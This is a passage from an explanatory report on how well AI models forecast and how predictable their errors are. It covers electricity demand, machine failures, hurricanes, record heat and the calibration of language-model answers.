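Fine-tuning helped in Texas and California, but other results are less favourable. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home. SAMFormer, a small network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28. TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters, had an average error of 4.49 after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned foundation models don't consistently beat small dedicated ones by enough to justify their size.

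This is weak evidence for a general claim. Two years of daily data are about 730 values, and each forecast covered 128 days, so the test can have included very few non-overlapping forecasts. Karaouli and colleagues also report a zero-shot error of 3.78 for another foundation model, TiRex, at the same forecast length. If the test days were the same, TiRex beat SAMFormer without training on the home's data.

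In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 review, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues found mixed results from fine-tuning, although they write in the abstract that it consistently improves accuracy over zero-shot use. On large datasets, adjusting a small number of Chronos-2's weights improved its probabilistic score by 3%. On small datasets, every fine-tuning method made that score worse, and updating all the weights raised the error from 0.423 to 0.577. Zero-shot Chronos-2 also had the best probabilistic score on energy data. Laglil and colleagues compared each model only with its own zero-shot version, so their results don't show whether a specialist model would have done better.

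The two papers' findings are therefore more consistent than their conclusions suggest, because the single home would count as a small dataset in the review. With so little data, a large network can fit random variation in one household's past instead of its regular habits. Obermeier and colleagues saw the same risk when they fine-tuned Chronos-2 on one series at a time. Its median error rose from 0.472 to 0.599, and for countries and companies it more than tripled. Yet the fine-tuned version produced the best forecast more often than any other model.

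The method of fine-tuning probably matters as well. Kaljevic and colleagues improved Chronos-2 on all three grids when it had no information about the next day. They took a quarter as many training steps as Laglil and colleagues did when updating all the weights, and their steps were a hundred times smaller. A utility would need to test a fine-tuned model on later data and keep the original in case it performed better.

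### Predicting machine failures

Machine failures are harder to learn than demand because they are rare. Maintenance crews usually prevent catastrophic failures, so most machines have few labelled faults (*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, 2026). The task also differs from ordinary forecasting. A forecasting model predicts a series' future values, while an engineer wants to know how long the engine has before it fails, possibly in an unpredictable way (*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, 2025).

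The most direct comparison concerns two types of Nokia device. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) fed five hours of sensor readings into Chronos-2, leaving its weights unchanged. They then trained a small second network to predict the number of days until the next failure from Chronos-2's internal representation of the readings, rather than from a forecast. The labels came from repair logs.

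This combination missed by an average of 44 days on the first device and 64 on the second. The best specialists, trained from scratch on the same readings, missed by 88 and 95 days. The improvement was smaller in root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight and fell from 98 days to 81 on the first device and from 94 to 85 on the second.

El-Ghoussani and colleagues trained only on readings that were followed by a recorded repair. Leaving out devices that haven't yet failed could make lifetimes look too short, just as leaving out cancer patients who are still alive would. The first device's 297,345 hourly samples also contain much less information about failure than that many independent samples would, because thousands of them can precede the same breakdown. The researchers leave calibration, missing sensors and training with few labels to future work.

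Studies of aircraft engines still mostly compare specialist models with one another. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) combines several networks and reports root-mean-square errors of 10.0 and 8.6 operating cycles on two sets of simulated NASA engines. The earlier methods in its comparison have errors of about 11 to 35 cycles, but none is a general time-series foundation model.

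Small general language models have done badly at diagnosing faults. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (2026) gave five of them evidence about faults in petrol and electric vehicles. Gemma 2 9B did best, but its zero-shot accuracy was too low to be usable. Three others named the right fault 33% to 41% of the time. The weakest, Phi-3.5 Mini, was right in 3% of cases in one scenario and 14% in the other. Its expected calibration error reached 0.86, which is possible only if it was highly confident in nearly all of its wrong answers. These models are small and old, so the result is weak evidence of what Claude or Gemini could do today.

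Pretraining plausibly explains the difference from the building study. A general model has been trained on many pictures of brick walls and tiled roofs paired with words that name them, so it has in effect already had labelled examples. Little in its pretraining connects a pattern in one machine's vibration with a cracked bearing. Chronos-2 could summarise the Nokia readings well because rises, cycles and sudden jumps look similar in many kinds of series, but the second network still had to learn from repair logs which patterns come before a failure.

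Some researchers therefore pretrain models on machine data alone. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes one such model, UniFault, which was pretrained on about nine billion measurements from ten bearing datasets. Its developers fine-tuned it with 100 labelled samples and tested it on three datasets, all of which are also listed as pretraining data. Unless the developers held out the test recordings from pretraining, good results would not show that UniFault can diagnose an unfamiliar machine.

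*YOTOnet* (2026) addresses that question more directly by testing on types of data left out of training. Across 30 such splits, zero-shot results improved as the number of training domains rose from one to four. With 256 labelled samples from the new setting, the model reached an F1 of 0.99. *An LLM-based Two-Stage Transformer Framework for Cross-Domain Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports 92.6% accuracy using a tenth of the labels and 96.7% using 70% of the data from the new setting. A laboratory can easily produce a few hundred labelled faults by damaging bearings on purpose, but a factory may not see that many in years.

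As with sepsis, real faults are rare, so a model would raise many false alarms. If one bearing in 1,000 is faulty, a model that correctly classifies 97% of faulty bearings and 97% of healthy ones would flag about 30 healthy bearings in every 1,000 it checks.

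## Forecasting hurricanes and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters have decades of detailed global data, but the storms and heatwaves that do the most damage are among the rarest events in those data, and some exceed anything on record. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know where a hurricane will land and how strong it will be. AI models are now very good at forecasting where a hurricane will land, but their record on forecasting its strength is mixed.

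### Three kinds of forecaster

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the weather changes. Researchers usually compare AI models with the physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with an earlier forecast. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If ten of the 50 show a hurricane hitting a city, the forecast probability is 20%.

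An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in as input until it reaches day 10 or 15. Most of these models were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. Early ones, such as GraphCast, produce a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer Google DeepMind models that produce ensembles of forecasts. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it in 20 steps into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different forecast. WeatherNext 2 combines four separately trained networks and adds random variations within each. These models are specialists because they forecast only the weather, though they cover far more than a sepsis alert does.

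Microsoft's Aurora is closer to a foundation model. Its developers pretrained it on many kinds of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for separate tasks, including air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. It gives a single forecast, so a user who wants an ensemble has to run it from several starting points. The slides for Zhang, Fischer and colleagues' *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) list Aurora among the AI models with smaller cyclone track errors than ECMWF's main physics forecast. The larger comparisons described below did not include Aurora, so they can't show whether its broader training is an advantage.

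### Where a storm will go

DeepMind described its cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in *Nature* in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the recorded tracks and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its average position error at three days was around 100 km.

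In 2026, DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. If a storm has a 1% chance of turning towards a particular city, an ensemble of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one such track, while an ensemble of 1,000 should include about ten. The larger ensemble reduces sampling noise, but it can't correct a model that produces such turns too rarely.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using the DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that it would move towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

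Results for the whole season are better evidence than one storm. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's model had lower track errors than every other public model in the comparison, and its errors were up to 30% lower than those of the NHC's official forecast at five days. The figures came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who is listed as a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

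Part of that 30% may be deliberate. NHC forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because a city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early forecasts jumped around far more.

Chalumeau and colleagues, mainly at the French research institute Inria and the insurer AXA, tested the models on hurricane-strength storms from all oceans. They turned each ensemble into a map of probability density and looked up the value at the storm's actual position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the actual position a higher density than ECMWF's physics ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did for 78%. The average difference in logarithmic score between WeatherNext 2 and the physics ensemble was 0.93, which corresponds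 to a density about 2.5 times as high for WeatherNext 2.

The lead was much smaller in an earlier test on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble for 68% of them, with a density about 1.2 times as high. The storms and the physics ensemble also differed between the two tests, so better AI models may explain only part of the change.

The score counts only the forecasts in which a tracking program could find the storm. In 2025, the program found it in 79% of WeatherNext 2's forecasts and 66% of the physics forecasts, so WeatherNext 2's lead did not come from having more of its forecasts excluded. But the researchers selected storms that had reached hurricane strength, so the test doesn't measure how often a model predicts a hurricane that never forms. They also cite TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, in which an American physics ensemble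 predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

### How strong a storm will become

A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data, while its strength depends on small-scale processes near its core. Forecasters have therefore traditionally used global models to predict the path and separate high-resolution hurricane models to predict the strength.

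WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts both a hurricane's track and its strength. In DeepMind's own tests, its three-day forecasts of wind speed were off by about 11 knots on average, a smaller error than that of HWRF, a physics model built specifically for hurricanes. For the 2026 season, Lowry finds its strength forecasts about as accurate as the NHC's official ones. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a program that combines the leading models and corrects their biases as the season goes on.

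Other AI models have been worse at forecasting storm strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated peak winds for the first several days of a forecast, while the physics ensemble's bias stayed below 10%. According to Lowry, ECMWF's AI model predicted strength less accurately in 2025 than a forecast based only on past averages would have.

In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF describes a second model that corrects the underestimates. Lowry reports that in a retrospective test on the 2025 storms, it cut the error in forecast strength to a third of its original size. So far the correction works on the single forecast, but ECMWF has not yet tested it on the ensembles that forecasters rely on for probabilities.

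The weak winds probably come largely from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast storms that are too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones uses the same type of network as WeatherNext 2 but was also trained on the recorded strengths of real storms, which may be why it does better. These studies don't compare the two models side by side, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

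### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an older AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

1. They took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold roughly removes Categories 3 to 5. It took out a quarter of the data.
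2. As a control, they made a second dataset of the same size by removing other moments at random and keeping all the strong storms.
3. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each dataset, and five more on the full data.
4. They had all the copies forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms below 970 hPa in ERA5. Each copy made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting points.

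The copies trained on the full data and on the control data forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. Forecasts from the copies trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. Given a storm that was already below 988 hPa, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were about as good as the others at forecasting storm tracks, weaker storms and global weather, so the usual accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

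Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023 after its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. All 255 forecasts from the model copies trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken at first and never reach Category 5. A forecaster who took their agreement as a reason for confidence would have been misled.

The training data included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from heat released by condensing water vapor.

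Sun and colleagues also trained copies of FourCastNet with strong storms removed from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These copies predicted that the Category 5 storms in that region would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the copies trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

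The experiment is strong evidence about FourCastNet because the control rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. Sun and colleagues expect the limit to apply to newer models and to weather foundation models, which learn similarly, but they did not test any of them. The natural next experiment would be to retrain a model such as WeatherNext 2 on data without strong storms.

One possible remedy is to add artificial storms to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012, and its minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They got similar results with four other hurricanes. These results don't show whether training on such storms improves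 forecasts of real ones.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested extrapolation without retraining any models. For each land location and calendar month, they found the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that was more extreme, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce thousands of records, so there were far fewer independent events.

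Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, and all of them forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and the more a record exceeded the previous one, the more they underestimated it. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018.

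In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this gap comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast. The AI models in that study were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of reaching 34°C and a 30% chance of reaching 41°C. The average is 36.1°C, which is below the record. HRES is a single simulation, so it can show 41°C.

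Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They included a recalibrated version of the physics ensemble, whose average and spread they adjusted using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers 12 hours to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Brier score for records, compared with the physics ensemble | Records observed for every 100 forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
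|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 148 | 39–45% |
| Physics, recalibrated | 14% better | 72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% better | about 95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 97 | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated. After recalibration, the physics ensemble missed far fewer records but predicted too many.

The AI models' lead depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The results in the table use the operational analysis, on which both AI models had been fine-tuned. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% to 19%. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter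 than every AI forecast, while 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble.

The argument about averages probably doesn't explain all of HRES's advantage. A random forecast from the physics ensemble would be warmer than the ensemble's average about half the time, but Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than that average in more than 80% of the record cases. HRES may run warmer in general, or its finer grid may give it real information about extreme heat. Zhang and colleagues also raised and lowered all the forecasts by varying amounts, which should largely make up for muted predictions, and HRES still identified records more reliably than GraphCast.

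The comparison of ensembles is more useful for heat warnings because forecasters act on probabilities and the models are newer. However, it covers only one year and does not cover cold or wind, for which the HRES results still apply. The records also date from before 2018, so the AI models' later fine-tuning may have included some days hotter than those records.

These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so global training data already includes similar examples. The FourCastNet copies that failed were trained on data with no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere in the world.

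### A physics model as a check

Forecasters can tell in advance that an AI weather model is likely to fail on an event stronger than any similar event in its training data, whereas Epic's customers could not predict which sepsis cases the alert would miss.

Forecasters can sometimes tell from the current weather alone that an AI model's forecast may be unreliable. If a cyclone's pressure is already lower than that of any cyclone in the training data, they have reason to distrust a forecast that it will weaken. If the storm still looks ordinary, a physics model that predicts much greater strengthening can alert them, because its equations don't depend on similar storms having occurred before. A second AI model is a weaker check, since Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events.

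The physics model can also be wrong. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 after its winds reached 190 miles per hour, which tied the Atlantic record, according to The Watchers. DeepMind says its model helped the NHC predict the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall. The main American physics model, GFS, kept forecasting that the storm would turn out to sea, and its average five-day track error was over 500 miles, according to Gizmodo. When the two kinds of model disagree, forecasters know to look more closely, but they still have to decide which one to trust.

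Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one is not a fully independent check. Most AI weather models start from an analysis that a physics-based system produced, so an error in that analysis can affect both forecasts. This dependence is also a practical reason to keep the physics systems running. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running both kinds of model in parallel. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief that their study was a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly.

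None of these studies tested a general language model, so they provide no evidence that one can compete at this task. The input alone would be a serious obstacle, because a single variable such as surface temperature takes 1,038,240 numbers on the grid these AI models use, and a forecast needs many variables at several heights. A language model set up as an agent could more plausibly run WeatherNext, whose code and weights are public, and explain the forecast to a mayor.

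## Predicting which answers will be wrong

Weather forecasters can compare an AI forecast with a physics model, but a doctor reading a language model's answer usually has only the answer, the model's stated confidence and a sense of how hard the question was. Several groups have measured how well these clues predict which answers are wrong.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

The best-known early study is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 language models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They measured each item's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it, and classified each answer as correct, wrong or avoided.

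Models made more errors on harder items, so difficulty helped predict which answers would be wrong, but almost no level was easy enough to rule errors out. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, and it was close to perfect only on the easier science questions. The oldest models often gave no usable answer. GPT-4 almost always answered, but it gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had failed to answer. Models were also rarely more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones.

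The participants who judged the models' answers did not make up for this. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check, but they did so more often on other questions. Most participants were not experts, so a cardiologist reading an answer about the heart might do better. The paper's title is also more negative than its results, because the larger, tuned models gave more correct answers and depended less on how a question was worded.

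In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models released too late for the study. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that the faults persisted but not how common they were. By 2026, models from different developers varied widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, measures the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct. The other responses in that group are partly correct answers and cases where the model declined to answer. The share was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

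### Reliability measured in four parts

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four aspects of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks with a sound answer key.

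| Aspect | How the researchers measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Little |
| Robustness | Rephrased instructions, made tools fail or changed data formats, then compared accuracy with normal runs | High throughout for tool failures and formats; modest gains for rephrasing |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was and compared this with the result | Better calibration; confidence separated successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
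| Safety | Had a language model check the logs for broken rules and rate the harm | Fewer violations |

The score for consistent results is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs per task, an agent gets 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would average 0.2, so low scores look slightly better than they should.

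Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum, so they could hardly rise. But the predictability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score, rises with accuracy even if the agent can't tell which tasks it has failed. An agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%.

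GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the tasks on the researchers' dashboard page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its predictability was 0.844, which is one minus its Brier score of 0.156. A constant forecast of 79.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.163, so the model's confidence was hardly more informative than its average success rate. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 for telling successes from failures, but this figure is uncertain because 26 tasks run five times each produced only about 27 failures, mostly repeated failures on the same few tasks. On GAIA, the page *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 62.8% and a predictability of 0.80. Its Brier score was therefore 0.20, compared with 0.23 for a constant forecast, so its confidence was somewhat more useful there.

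Testing a model only once can miss inconsistency. *Beyond accuracy*, a July 2026 study, tested 12 language models on assessment work for medical teachers, running each model three times. Several made no errors in the runs they finished, but failed to finish at least one. The study also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which 83% of single runs reversed the order of at least one pair of models relative to the majority result of three runs.

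### Rating a question before asking it

Stated confidence comes after the answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, predict success from the question alone:

1. GPT-4o rates each of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how much text the reader has to search. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. Another rating records how hard the answer is to guess.
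2. Fifteen language models answer the questions.
3. For each model, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) learns which ratings go with right and wrong answers. It then gives the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly.

One of the 15 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability rating of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales, meaning it solved about half the questions at that level. It got 90.5% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically rate 2 or lower on those scales, but only 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, where ratings reach 4 and 5.

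Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the forests' predictions had an AUROC of 0.84 on question types they were trained on. This fell to 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Calibration stayed good, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 on familiar questions and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the project, says the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been 71% accurate.

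The method may work less well for current models. The most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. In the 2025 version of the paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, moving to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attributed much of this to a shortage of very hard questions. The questions also had answers that a well-informed person could work out, whereas a patient's return to hospital within a month depends partly on future events, which a difficulty rating can't reveal.

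A router is a program that sends each question to a cheap or an expensive language model. Companies that sell routers claim their products can judge how hard a question is. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. The routers' choices were at most weakly related to difficulty, and none beat picking at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which also built a router, but their own did no better than the random choice. On the hardest questions, the cheap model and the expensive one often both fail, so using a stronger model is an unreliable way to avoid errors on those questions.

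### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold, and people handle the remaining cases. Lowering the threshold lets the model answer more cases, usually with a higher error rate. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases answered.

Suppose two models, C and D, each get 900 of 1,000 cases right. Model C's confidence tends to be low on the cases it gets wrong, while model D's confidence is unrelated to its errors.

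| Cases answered, most confident first | Model C: wrong answers | Model C: error rate | Model D: wrong answers | Model D: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 50 | 10% |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 80 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

If a hospital let each model answer 800 cases, Model C would make 20 errors and Model D would make 80. The area under the curve, which summarizes this in one number, is about 0.024 for Model C and 0.10 for Model D. The best possible value at this accuracy is 0.005.

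Model C would have got 80 of the other 200 cases wrong, so referring them to staff reduces the hospital's total errors only if the staff make fewer than 80 mistakes. That isn't certain, since cases that are hard for a model may be hard for doctors too. When two specialists in childhood diabetes read Cedar's evidence, at least one of them repeated nearly every mistake.

The AUROC of Model C's confidence is 0.87, well above GPT-5.5's 0.72 on τ-bench. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, referring the 200 least confident cases catches about 45 of the 100 errors at an AUROC of 0.72, and about 50 at 0.75, the figure for rated demands on new benchmarks. Both are more than the 20 that a random selection would catch, but around half the errors remain in the cases nobody checks.

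Specialist models can be overconfident too. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small clinical language models to predict a single outcome from hospital notes. To make the models' confidence better match their accuracy, it added a penalty for confident mistakes and pulled each patient's predicted risk towards the rate among patients with similar notes. For death within 30 days, the area under the risk–coverage curve fell from 0.024 to 0.009, while the AUROC barely changed (0.881 to 0.890). Averaging several separately trained models, a common alternative, lowered the area only to 0.020.

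Ordinary recalibration might have produced much of the same improvement. The original training gave extra weight to the rare outcome, which tends to inflate predicted risks. The main comparison did not include a recalibrated model. A small area can also be misleading when the outcome is rare. For death in hospital, where answering "no" was nearly always right, the improved model's area was 0.011 even though it ranked patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.641.

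### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers to guarantee a particular error rate, which selective prediction does not do. For example, if a model gives probabilities for several diagnoses, a hospital could use conformal prediction to produce lists that include the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

1. The hospital runs the model on 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means a bad miss.
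2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or lower, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If Y is the true diagnosis and C(X) is the list for a patient with record X, then

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 90%

The proof depends only on how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. This holds for any model, including gradient-boosted trees and a general language model, though a bad model produces longer lists. The 90% is an average over possible sets of past patients, and with only 99 past patients, the true figure at one hospital could easily be 87% or 93%.

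The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. Suppose 10% of patients have an unusual form of a disease. Lists that include the true diagnosis for only 54% of those patients and 94% of the rest still meet the 90% target.

The proof doesn't hold under distribution shift, because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the share of unusual patients rises from 10% to 40%, the lists contain the true diagnosis only 78% of the time (0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 54%), although the model and the threshold are unchanged. The hospital could set a separate threshold for the unusual patients, but only if it had noticed the change and knew who they were.

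For yes-or-no predictions, a promise that 90% of lists will include the truth can be weaker than it sounds. A list with both "yes" and "no" always includes the truth. If 500 of 1,000 patients get such a list, all 100 permitted misses can fall among the other 500, for an error rate of 20% in that group. And if 2.6% of patients die, as in MedJev's test, a model that lists only "survives" for everyone meets the 90% target because it is right 97.4% of the time.

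### Specialists and unfamiliar records

A specialist model is much easier to test for failures than a general one. eCARTv5 takes 97 fixed inputs and returns one number, so a hospital can run it on every past admission and compare its errors by ward, age group or sex. The same record always produces the same score, so staff can reproduce any mistake they find. No test can cover every combination of 97 inputs, but a monotonic constraint guarantees some properties for every possible record, so a bank or hospital doesn't need to test for them.

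None of this helps the model detect a strange record. Suppose a nurse types a heart rate of 1,180 instead of 118. A decision tree only checks which side of each split a value falls on. If the highest split is at 150 beats per minute, the model treats 1,180 exactly like 151 and returns an ordinary-looking score. The FourCastNet copies trained without strong storms failed similarly, producing matching forecasts that were confident but wrong.

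A general language model could flag a mistyped heart rate of 1,180 beats per minute as impossible, but only if the hospital lets it write comments rather than return just a probability. A simple range check on the specialist model's inputs would also catch this error. Odd combinations of individually normal values are harder to catch, and for these the hospital needs a separate program that measures how far a record is from the training data.

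The fairest way to compare how well the two kinds of model identify their likely errors would be to run both on the same patients and compare their risk–coverage curves. Lee and colleagues tested MedJev and XGBoost on the same patients, but they measured ranking and calibration, not how well each model's confidence picked out its errors. Their results do show that good calibration on exam questions does not guarantee good calibration when predicting patient outcomes. MedJev's confidence was well calibrated on three sets of medical questions, with an expected calibration error between 0.028 and 0.063, but before recalibration the model greatly overstated patients' risk of dying in hospital.

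### Errors that coincide

A missed diagnosis does less harm if the next hospital catches it, but when many hospitals use the same model, they may all miss it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution but leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judgements would.

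Suppose two hospitals each miss 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same patient 1% of the time. If their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, which is about 7% at ρ = 0.68.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.7 between separate runs of the same language model on forecasting questions. N forecasters whose errors all have correlation ρ with each other are roughly equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5.2 points, which is no measurable improvement on the 70.2% for one copy working alone.

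Comparing answers from different companies' models is less useful for finding errors when the models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

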